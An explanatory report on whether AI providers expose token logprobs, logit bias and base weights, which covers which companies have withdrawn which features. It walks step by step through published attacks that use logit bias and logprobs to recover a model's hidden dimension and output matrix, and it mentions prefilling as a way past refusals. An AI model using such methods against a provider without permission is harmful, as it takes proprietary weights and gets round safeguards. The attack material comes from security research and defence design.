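# Whether to expose a language model's logits or base weights, and to whom

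## What are logits, token probabilities and base weights?

A large language model continues text by computing a score, called a logit, for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The model's weights, billions of numbers fixed by training, determine these scores. A chat product shows only the resulting text. A provider, meaning a company that runs a model on its own servers, has to compute the logits to produce a reply, and can then discard them or pass them on. It can also publish the weights for download. It can give different people different access, for example by letting a safety tester under contract see more than a member of the public does.

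An article on the website of the publisher O'Reilly (2026) examines what providers leave out of their APIs, the interfaces through which other programs send requests to a hosted model. It lists token probabilities among the things providers could show at almost no cost, and treats withholding them as a policy choice. The article accepts that providers have something to lose, because the more an API returns with each reply, the more easily a competitor can train an imitation on those replies. How much they could lose depends on what information the probabilities contain.

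### How a model picks the next token

When a language model is given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", software first splits the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the model's fixed vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the vocabulary size as 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's layers then turn the tokens into a list of numbers, the internal state, which holds everything the model will use to choose the next token. The length of this list is called the hidden dimension. In LLaMA it is several times smaller than the vocabulary, ranging from 4,096 to 8,192 depending on the size of the model.

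One layer remains. The output matrix has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the internal state gives one logit per token. With g for the internal state and W for the output matrix, the logits z are:

z = W · g

A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and on its own it means little. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and then divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

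pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials sum to 11.107, and the rest is division.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
| Lyon | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
| a | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

The software then picks a token. It could always take the most likely one, here "Paris", but more often it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Paris" comes up about two times in three. Many APIs let the user adjust this draw with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax step. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.665 to 0.867. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again for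 the next one. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, and someone who reads only the text sees only the chosen token from each.

The last column of the table gives the natural logarithm of each probability, called the logprob, which is the form that APIs usually report. As Dong (2025) explains in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a logprob of 0 means certainty, and the further below 0 it is, the less likely the token. Logarithms are practical because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which quickly becomes tiny as the passage gets longer. For example, the product for a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has thirty zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit, while their logprobs add up to about −69.

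Logprobs reveal everything about the logits except a constant added to all of them. If we add 10 to each logit in the example, making them 12, 11 and 10, every exponential grows by the same factor, and so does their sum, so the probabilities stay the same. Each logprob in the table is the original logit minus 2.41, the logarithm of 11.107, but nobody can tell from the logprobs alone whether the model started from 2, 1 and 0 or from 12, 11 and 10. For most purposes the user loses nothing, because only the gaps between logits affect the text, and logprobs preserve those gaps ("Paris" stays exactly 1 above "Lyon"). The number of tokens the list covers matters much more.

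### Top-k logprobs and logit bias

APIs that report logprobs usually report them only for the k most likely tokens at each position (the top k). OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs, gives the maximum k as 20 and warns that support for the API's settings varies by model. Google's limit is also 20, according to Dong's guide. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned logprobs for every possible token.

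In an example from Dong, a model labels a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. The chosen label, "Neutral", has a logprob of −0.0214, compared with −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". These correspond to probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. They sum to about 0.99, so a user who sees only these three knows that all other tokens share the remaining 1%, but not how it is divided among them.

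With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a list of 20 omits 99,980. Those tokens may have very little combined probability, but their logits may still hold a good deal of information about the model's internal state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses the number of visible logits as a scale between the generated text and the full internal state. The top two logits can carry slightly more information than the text, and each further logit adds more.

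A user who receives only text can still estimate probabilities by asking the same thing repeatedly and counting how often each answer appears. Estimating the 0.090 for "a" in the three-token example to a standard error of 0.01 takes about 800 repeats, assuming that the provider samples tokens directly from the model's probabilities. With logprobs, the user can get the figure from one request.

Logit bias lets the user change the logits instead of reading them. OpenAI accepts a value between −100 and 100 for any token the user names, and adds it to that token's logit before sampling. A bias of 2 on "a" would raise its logit from 0 to 2, the same as that of "Paris", and give each token a probability of 0.422. A bias of −100 in effect bans a token, and 100 forces it. Developers use the setting to restrict a model to a fixed set of answers, for example, or to exclude certain words. Logit bias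 can also expose logprobs that the API would otherwise hide, because a large enough bias pushes a hidden token into the visible top k, where the user can read its logprob. Carlini and colleagues did this across the vocabulary to reconstruct the full list of logits up to a shift.

### Base models and post-trained models

A developer will usually have at least two versions of a given language model, and they behave very differently. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the model is trained only to predict what comes next in books, web pages, code and other documents. A model that has been through pretraining and no later phase is usually called a base model, as in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a piece from the AI company Anthropic. "Base weights" are a base model's weights.

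A base model continues a question as it would the start of any other document. For the teaching page *How language models are trained* (2026), staff at the University of New Mexico prompted the base version of Ministral-3-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, with "List three causes of World War I." The model continued the text as if it were on a homework-help website, including user names, ID numbers and timestamps.

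Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust the weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The model also acquires most of its tendency to refuse certain requests at this stage. However, Marks and colleagues point out that a base model will act as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript of one, and they mention earlier work that did this with fourteen sample conversations. Without such a prompt, a base model has no consistent tendency to take on that role.

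Post-training changes a model's weights, so the base and post-trained versions give different logits for the same prompt. A developer therefore has to decide both which version to expose and how much access to give. Publishing a post-trained model's weights does not release the base weights, and a developer could in principle offer logprobs from a base model while keeping its weights private.

### A ladder of access

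Access to a model can be ranked roughly by depth. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used a similar ranking in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* to measure how well auditors do with different levels of access. In their language model tests, the auditor started with the reply text, then also got word probabilities, then the model's inner layers one by one, working back from the output. Each level included everything before it.

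The next table uses two new terms, activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers inside the model's layers while it processes a particular text; the internal state is one set of them. Gradients measure how much a result would change if one of the model's inputs, activations or weights changed slightly. A tester can use them to search for a failure systematically instead of by trial and error.

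| What the provider gives | What the holder can do | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Read replies; estimate probabilities by asking many times | Yes: it can close an account or retire the model |
| Top-k logprobs | See how firmly the model favoured each token, and the runners-up | Yes, by switching off the API field, but users keep what they saved |
| All logits | Get the exact probability of any token, however unlikely; work out the hidden dimension | As for top-k logprobs |
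| Activations and gradients | Study and alter the model's inner workings; search directly for inputs that make it fail | Yes, as long as the model stays on the provider's servers |
| Downloadable weights | All of the above, plus retrain, modify, copy and pass on the model, unobserved | No |

Anyone who has a model's weights also has every other row of the table for that model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model partly as one that the user can run on any input to get the full probability distribution. The weights do not include the training data or the developer's own test results.

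People who test AI systems often use a coarser set of labels, borrowed from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and examine outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities. White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own data). The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run any process on a model but not copy its weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a developer can offer white-box methods through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers.

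"Grey-box" access can mean seeing twenty logprobs or inspecting individual neurons, so the term is of little use unless one knows which numbers the tester gets. Sources also disagree about where it ends. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box and de facto white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and count it as white-box only when testers can define their own training objective.

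### What a provider can take back

A provider can remove an API feature for everyone at once. OpenAI's API once returned logprobs for the tokens of the user's prompt as well as for the reply, and Carlini and colleagues record that the company later removed the option. Removing it stops new queries but doesn't affect logprobs that users have already stored or models already trained on them.

While a model stays on its provider's servers, the provider can also monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off users, update the safeguards or shut the model down, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). None of these controls work on a downloaded copy. Its holder can remove the safety training and share the result, and the developer may never find out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly notes that if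 a model turns out to be hazardous, the developer can patch or withdraw it if it is closed but cannot recall it if it is open.

Releasing a model's weights is not quite irreversible in practice, because hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delist the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, describes delisting as a significant barrier to many casual bad actors. Determined ones can still find a copy that somebody else has stored or uploaded again.

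The same permanence is a major reason people who download weights value them. A developer can change a hosted model without changing its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the work done on them. A researcher who has downloaded a model can keep using that exact version even if the developer withdraws it.

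Running a large model's weights takes expensive hardware. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated the hardware needed in early 2025 to run two of the strongest open-weight models on one's own machines. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight high-end graphics processors, costing about $200,000, even with each weight stored at reduced precision. For DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the processors cost $256,000. Users can instead rent such hardware or pay another company to host the model, and much smaller models run on a personal computer. But when one of the largest models is released to everyone, at first only those who can pay for the machines can run it. Compression methods lower that cost over time, and the developer cannot raise it again.

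## What do AI companies expose today, and what have they withdrawn?

Most companies that sell access to a model through an API return less information about each token than they did a few years ago. Anthropic has never provided logprobs. Google provides the top 20, but only for older Gemini models. OpenAI refused logprobs for the original GPT-5 but allows them, on one condition, for several later models. O'Reilly is right about Anthropic, but says without these qualifications that Google provides the top 20 and that OpenAI provides none for its GPT-5 models.

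| Models | Logprobs | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | November 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | November 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off | Early 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No | Early 2026 |
| Google Gemini 4 | Unclear; absent from Google's migration guide | December 2026 |
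| Google Gemini 3.x | No | Summer 2026 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, up to 20 | Summer 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude | No | 2026 |

Comparisons like this go out of date within months. In April 2026, *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) still listed Gemini as returning the top 20 and had a single "no" for GPT-5.

### OpenAI's condition: no reasoning

Most current models write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text, before they answer. OpenAI's API has a setting for how much reasoning a model does, and at the lowest value, "none", the model answers straight away. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept requests for logprobs only at "none", while the original GPT-5 and its smaller versions return an error, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. GPT-5.2 defaulted to "none", so developers could get its logprobs without changing the setting.

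OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has the same rule, but fewer models can meet the condition. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes there as its most intelligent model, and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting. GPT-6 Sol has one, so a developer who upgrades from it to GPT-6.1 Sol loses logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra also has a "none" setting, but its default is "medium".

Switching reasoning off also changes what the probabilities measure. By the time a reasoning model starts on its answer, the trace has usually settled what the answer will be, and the answer's tokens get probabilities close to 1. Another run might produce a different trace and a different answer, with equally high probabilities. The overall chance of an answer is an average over all the traces the model could have written:

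P(answer) = Σ P(trace) · P(answer | trace)

When a model reasons before answering, the overall probability of an answer is an average over the reasoning traces it might produce. Logprobs for the answer in one reply would show only its probability given that reply's trace. With reasoning off, a single request gives the answer's probability directly, but the model may do much worse on a hard question without its reasoning.

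Developers have also found that logprobs don't always work where OpenAI allows them. In tests posted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 returned the top five tokens at each position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned only the top one, and gave a server error when developers requested more. GPT-5.4 later returned all 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These errors look more like a fault than a policy, because the API has separate error messages for models that don't support logprobs and for users who lack permission.

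In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on the same forum, a developer reported that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list of logprobs whenever the request also used structured output, a mode that forces the reply into a fixed format. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs in that mode. Using the two together matters for sorting texts into categories, where a developer wants both a label from a fixed list and the probability the model gave it.

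### Google's retreat from logprobs

Google has switched logprobs on and off several times. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reached a daily quota after three requests. Another user, in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, reported that over almost a year, logprobs worked through one of Google's two interfaces, then the other, then both, then neither.

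Preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned logprobs at first. Developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that in the spring of 2026, requests that had worked until then began to fail with a message that the models did not support logprobs. That summer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked Google whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that this was "WAI" ("working as intended") and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". A two-line forum reply is thin evidence of a company's policy, but it is consistent with the error message that others had received.

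J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before 18 September 2026, and it shut down the Gemini 2.0 models in June. New Gemini API users therefore cannot use either generation.

As of 3 December 2026, Google's migration guide for Gemini 4 lists many settings that developers must remove. Logprobs are not among them, but that doesn't show that the models return any. Google's newer interface, the Interactions API, launched in December 2025 without the fields for requesting logprobs, as a developer pointed out in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

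### Counting replies has become harder too

Users can estimate a model's probabilities by repeating a request and counting the answers. This works best when they control how tokens are sampled, but providers have also been removing those controls. In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature and a related setting called top-p. Developers moving to Gemini 4 must remove both settings from their requests and stop asking for several replies in one request. A user who counts Gemini 4's replies doesn't know what temperature Google used, and so can't reliably convert the counts into the model's own probabilities.

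Repeated sampling also can't reveal tokens that top-p has removed. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, and discards the rest before the draw. According to one developer in the OpenAI thread, GPT-5 models used to reject any top-p value other than 0.98. In the restaurant example, "Neutral" had a probability of 0.979, "Positive" 0.008 and "Negative" 0.004. If a provider applied a 0.98 cut-off there, "Neutral" and "Positive" together would pass it, so the software would discard "Negative" and repeated sampling would never produce it. Logprobs taken before the cut-off would show "Negative" without any repeats.

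### Anthropic and the smaller providers

Anthropic has never returned logprobs through its API, and Liu and colleagues also list Claude as giving no probabilities. However, in April 2026 Anthropic still let users adjust how Claude sampled tokens.

As of 2025, DeepSeek returned up to 20 logprobs per token for its ordinary chat model and an error for its reasoning model, a split similar to OpenAI's. xAI returned at most eight per token. Mistral's chat API had no logprobs field, but anyone could download many of its models and compute the logprobs themselves.

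Logit bias is also less widely available than it was. When Carlini and colleagues studied it, OpenAI let users adjust up to 300 tokens per request. By August 2025, Microsoft listed logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models on Azure, the cloud service through which it sells OpenAI's models. Limits can also depend on the host. Liu and colleagues give a limit of five logprobs on Azure, compared with 20 for GPT-4 from OpenAI.

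### What companies have withdrawn, in order

OpenAI's early completion models continued whatever text they were given, with no division into user and assistant turns. The API's "echo" option returned the prompt along with the continuation. If the user also turned on logprobs, the API returned the logprob of every token in the prompt. A single request could therefore score any text, such as a sentence from a newspaper or one of four answers to an exam question.

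In 2023, OpenAI stopped accepting the `echo` and `logprobs` options together for its instruction-following completion model. A user could still score a text one token at a time, by sending the first token and reading the logprob of the second, then sending the first two and reading the logprob of the third, and so on. This takes about 100 requests instead of one for a 100-token passage, and it fails wherever the actual next token is not among the top k tokens whose logprobs the API returns.

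The next restrictions came in 2024, after Carlini and colleagues warned providers that logprobs and logit bias together revealed part of a model's weights. The researchers report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The companies still offered logprobs after these changes, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues later studied GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 with a method that needs 20 logprobs from a single call (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*).

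Reasoning models also produce a reasoning trace, which companies can show or withhold. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the trace. It also offered no logprobs, and a developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked them since that release. According to O'Reilly, OpenAI asks developers for a valid government ID before it gives them even the summaries. Anthropic at first showed full traces but switched to summaries with its later models, and Google now gives only summaries too. DeepSeek instead returned the full trace of its R1 model through its API in January 2025.

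OpenAI lets developers carry reasoning from one request to the next in encrypted form. It also has a function that compresses a long conversation into encrypted items, which OpenAI says are meant for continuation, not inspection. In both cases, developers store the material and send it back but can't read it.

The most recently withdrawn feature is prefilling, which let developers write the start of the model's answer. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each speaker begins. With prefilling, the developer's words go after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A developer who wants a reply in the data format JSON can supply the opening bracket, which makes the model less likely to add a chatty introduction. If the second half of an answer is wrong, the developer can also keep the first half and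 have the model rewrite the rest.

Prefilling can also help someone get past a refusal. A model that would normally decline a request may comply if its answer already begins with agreement. O'Reilly cites a study in which such attacks worked very well against leading open-weight models, where nobody can switch prefilling off.

Anthropic stopped supporting prefilling in new models starting with Claude 4.6, released in early 2026. Google also tells developers to remove prefilled turns when they move to Gemini 4. Without prefilling, users of a chat model also can no longer score a text piece by piece, even where logprobs are still available, because they can only enter the text as their own words, not as the beginning of the model's reply.

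### Hosted base models

The first language models OpenAI sold were base models. The API it opened in 2020 offered GPT-3 in several sizes, including ada, babbage and davinci. OpenAI shut these down in January 2024 and replaced them with two other base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. In September 2025 it announced that it would retire those a year later.

Access to stronger base models was narrower. OpenAI offered the base model behind GPT-3.5 as code-davinci-002 until March 2023, when it gave users a few days' notice that it would shut the model down. Researchers objected that they could not repeat published experiments without it, and OpenAI kept it available to them through its Researcher Access Program. OpenAI also let a limited number of outside researchers use the base version of GPT-4, which it never put on general sale.

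A few companies have hosted base models whose weights are public. In 2024, the cloud company Hyperbolic sold access to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is too large for most people to run. Developers' own services tend to offer the assistant version instead. For example, the two open-weight Gemma 4 models that Google added to the Gemini API in April 2026 were both instruction-tuned.

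### Downloadable base models

Developers of open-weight models have differed over whether to include the base version. Meta published both the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. DeepSeek did the same for DeepSeek-V3 that December, as did the Chinese company Moonshot AI for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Mistral's Ministral 3 family, released in December 2025, also has base models, including the one that the University of New Mexico staff prompted about the First World War.

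OpenAI published only post-trained weights when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. When Alibaba released its Qwen3 family in April 2025, it published base versions of the smaller models but not of the two strongest, which have 32 billion and 235 billion weights. A model can therefore be called "open-weight" even if its base version is unavailable. A developer may also release a base version of one model but not of the next, so researchers have to check the list of files for each model.

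### Reasons given and reasons inferred

The companies have explained some of these decisions. When OpenAI announced o1, it gave three reasons for hiding the raw reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so it could not train the reasoning to comply with its content policies, and it did not want to show users reasoning without that training. Anthropic said in its documentation that it summarised reasoning to prevent misuse.

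Google recommends that developers drop the sampling controls because, it says, Gemini manages its own sampling "for optimal results". It restricted Gemini 2.5 to existing users to preserve computing capacity. Neither explanation accounts for the removal of logprobs, and the forum reply about Gemini 3 confirmed the removal without giving a reason. The 2024 changes have the clearest cause, since OpenAI and Google made them in response to an attack researchers had shown them.

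OpenAI has also cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding technical details of GPT-4, such as its size and architecture. Many outsiders think the same reasons apply to logprobs. An O'Reilly article points to the risk of distillation, in which competitors imitate a model, and suggests that companies may have removed prefilling because it gives attackers another way to attack the model. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from the companies' documentation.

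One developer in the OpenAI forum thread on GPT-5 had a more technical explanation. The developer believed that OpenAI had long run a second, altered softmax calculation just to produce logprobs for users, to hide special tokens and the probabilities of tokens below the top 20. On that theory, OpenAI probably dropped logprobs from its reasoning models because it no longer thought the extra calculation was worthwhile. OpenAI later offered logprobs again for GPT-5.1, which counts against a permanent decision to drop them but doesn't rule out the altered calculation.

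## What do token probabilities reveal about the model itself?

With enough logprobs, an outsider can work out a model's hidden dimension, most of the information in its output matrix, and the number format of its logits. In early 2024, two papers used the same piece of linear algebra to show how to find a commercial model's hidden dimension. One was by Carlini and colleagues, and the other was *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta.

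### The pattern in a model's logits

The internal state is much shorter than the list of logits that the output matrix produces from it, so the logits can't vary freely.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Its output matrix W has one row per token: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). To get a token's logit, we multiply the first number in the state by the first number in the token's row, do the same with the second numbers, and add the results. Three different prompts might produce these states and logits:

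| Internal state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The bottom list of logits equals twice the top one plus three times the middle one. For token 4, for example, 2 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 1. Every other state would also give some combination of the top two lists, so token 3's logit is always the sum of the logits of tokens 1 and 2, and token 4's is always twice token 1's minus token 2's. Someone who had never seen W could find these rules by comparing lists. The logits (1, 1, 1, 1) break the first rule, so no prompt can produce them.

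Lists are independent if none of them is a combination of the others, and the rank of a set of lists is the size of its largest independent group. Any two of the three lists here are independent, but all three together are not, so the rank is two, the same as the hidden dimension. In a real model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, the lists from the first 4,096 varied prompts will normally be independent, and the next one will be a combination of those. We can therefore find the hidden dimension by counting the independent lists.

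We can still find this pattern when an API returns logprobs instead of logits. Within each list, the logprobs differ from the logits by the same constant for every token, so subtracting token 1's logprob from each logprob cancels the constant. The three lists become (0, −1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, −1) and (0, 1, 3, −1), and the last is still twice the first plus three times the second.

However, the pattern appears only in lists that cover more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions. If the toy model's API returned logits for tokens 1 and 2 only, they could be any pair of numbers, and nobody could tell that they determined the other two logits. For the same reason, twenty logprobs don't reveal the width of a model with thousands of hidden dimensions. An outsider needs thousands of logits for the same prompt, and in 2024 logit bias was the way to get them.

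### Reading the hidden logits

The opening section's example had three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "a", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose an API shows only the top two, so "a" is hidden. If a user adds a bias of 5 to "a", it moves to the top, and the API returns logprobs of −0.066 for "a" and −3.066 for "Paris". The logprob of "a" is now 3 above that of "Paris", which had no bias. Subtracting the bias of 5 from this gap gives −2, so the original logit of "a" was 2 below that of "Paris".

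At the time, OpenAI's API returned five logprobs per token. One had to be the reference, so each request gave four new logits, and covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took 25,000 requests for a single prompt. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already described a slower version of this method that needed about one request per vocabulary token. Carlini and colleagues also sped up the process by using a large bias to make the model repeat one token and a smaller bias to keep four others in the top five. Each position in a long reply then gave four logits for a slightly different prompt.

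Finlayson and colleagues found another shortcut. Once a user knows the toy model's rules, they can calculate the other two logits from those of tokens 1 and 2. Similarly, a user who has collected enough complete lists from a real model can calculate each new list from a small part of it. The researchers estimated that this would take about 800 requests per list for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, instead of 25,000.

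### From lists of logits to the hidden dimension and the matrix

Computers round their numbers, so in practice no list is an exact combination of the others. Both teams handled this with singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a table of numbers into separate directions of variation and gives each a size, called a singular value. For the toy model, all but two singular values would be zero. For a real model, the values that would otherwise be zero are tiny instead, and the number of values before the sudden drop is the hidden dimension.

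Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models whose hidden dimensions they could check. For LLaMA 65B, the estimate was within 2 of the true value of 8,192. The one clear miss was GPT-2 Small, for which they estimated 757 instead of 768. They traced the difference to the model itself, which uses eleven of its dimensions so little that rounding hides them.

The decomposition also yields a version of the output matrix, but not the exact one. Suppose we replace the rows of the toy matrix with (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the state (2, 3) with (−1, 3). The logits are still 2, 3, 5 and 1. We could convert every other state in the same way, and the new model would then give the same logits as the old one for every prompt. In general, if G is any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo), then

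W · g = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g)

The user can recover W · G, where W is the weight matrix of the model's output layer and G is an unknown matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that for the usual model designs, no number of queries is enough to recover W exactly.

Even so, the user learns most of what is in the matrix. At the size of LLaMA 7B, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, while G has about 17 million. The researchers also showed that G can be narrowed down to a rotation or reflection, which would remove about half of the remaining uncertainty. But their method is far too slow for large models, and they demonstrated it only on one with 14 million parameters.

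### What the researchers took from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before attacking five of its models, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI confirmed that the hidden dimension they recovered for each model was exactly right.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
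| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports extracting the final-layer matrices of ada and babbage for $16 in total. After allowing for an unknown linear transformation, these were almost identical to the real ones. The paper only estimates the cost for three other models, to avoid putting their weights at risk. Its headline figure of under $2,000 for "gpt-3.5-turbo" is for the instruct version, and the chat version would have cost about four times as much.

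The researchers also used the same logprobs to infer how ada and babbage normalize their internal state. Many models rescale this state just before the last layer, using one of two common methods, LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm also subtracts the state's average, which removes one direction of variation. After correcting for a constant offset, the researchers found that direction missing from both models' data and concluded that both used LayerNorm.

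OpenAI asked the team not to publish the hidden dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models, but Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of token probabilities, which was harder than the theory suggests because the API sometimes gave slightly different answers to identical requests. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because hidden dimensions are usually powers of two and faulty lists would push the estimate up. From this they inferred the model probably had about 7 billion active parameters.

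That guess is much weaker than the measurement. It holds only if about 500 of the lists were faulty, and many models have hidden dimensions that are not powers of two, including OpenAI's own babbage-002 at 1,536. Estimating total size from width is even less reliable. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, could have far more parameters than its width suggests.

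Neither team recovered any layer before the last. The earlier layers include nonlinear steps, so their outputs don't combine as simply as logits do, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. The output matrix holds about 2% of the parameters in LLaMA 7B and about 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and the researchers saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning it.

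### Defences and their costs

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI changed its API to return logprobs calculated before logit bias was applied. Users could still use logit bias to make the model choose a token whose logprob was hidden, but this no longer revealed the logprob.

This made the attack more expensive but did not stop it. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so its choice shows which logit is higher. Suppose a user can see only the chosen word and wants to know how far the logit for "a" is below the logit for "Paris". If the user adds a bias of 2.5 to "a", the model picks "a". It picks "Paris" with a bias of 1.25, "Paris" again with 1.875, and then "a" with 2.19. The user keeps halving the range to close in on 2, the gap between the two logits.

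Searching for one token at a time is slow, but a user can bias hundreds of tokens in the same request and learn something about all of them from the one the model returns. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when the user could see biased logprobs. They also used the amount of information a single chosen token can carry to show that no method could do much better. They estimate that access to both logit bias and logprobs makes extraction about ten times cheaper. At ten times the price, extracting the output matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost about $20,000, a small sum for a rival AI company. Finlayson and colleagues add that the expensive first stage needs doing only once, because whoever completes it can publish the result for others to reuse.

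Showing fewer logprobs doesn't help much either, if those shown still respond to logit bias. Suppose that an API returned only the top token's logprob and allowed no bias except −1. If a user lowers the logit of "a" by 1, the probability that "a" loses goes to the other tokens, so the logprob of "Paris", the top token, rises from −0.408 to −0.349. From that rise, the user can calculate that "a" had a probability of 0.090, even though the API never returned its logprob. This method is less precise than the others and may need repeated requests.

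Removing logit bias altogether is the most direct defence, but developers would lose a tool for controlling wording and for steering a model in a way that imitates fine-tuning. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete lists of token probabilities from an API without logit bias. In principle, a user could set a very high temperature, which makes all tokens almost equally likely, and count how often each one appears. But measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million samples for a single prompt.

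A block-list would let users ban tokens but not promote them. Carlini and colleagues say that this would stop their attack while keeping some of the uses of logit bias. But if the list were unlimited and the API showed logprobs calculated after the ban, a user could ban the top 20 tokens to see the next 20, then ban those too, and work down through the vocabulary. A limit of a few hundred bans would keep the number of visible logits well below the hidden dimension of a large model.

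A provider could also refuse requests that use logit bias and logprobs together, as OpenAI did in 2023 with `echo` and `logprobs`. Developers could use either feature on its own, but attackers could still use the slower search.

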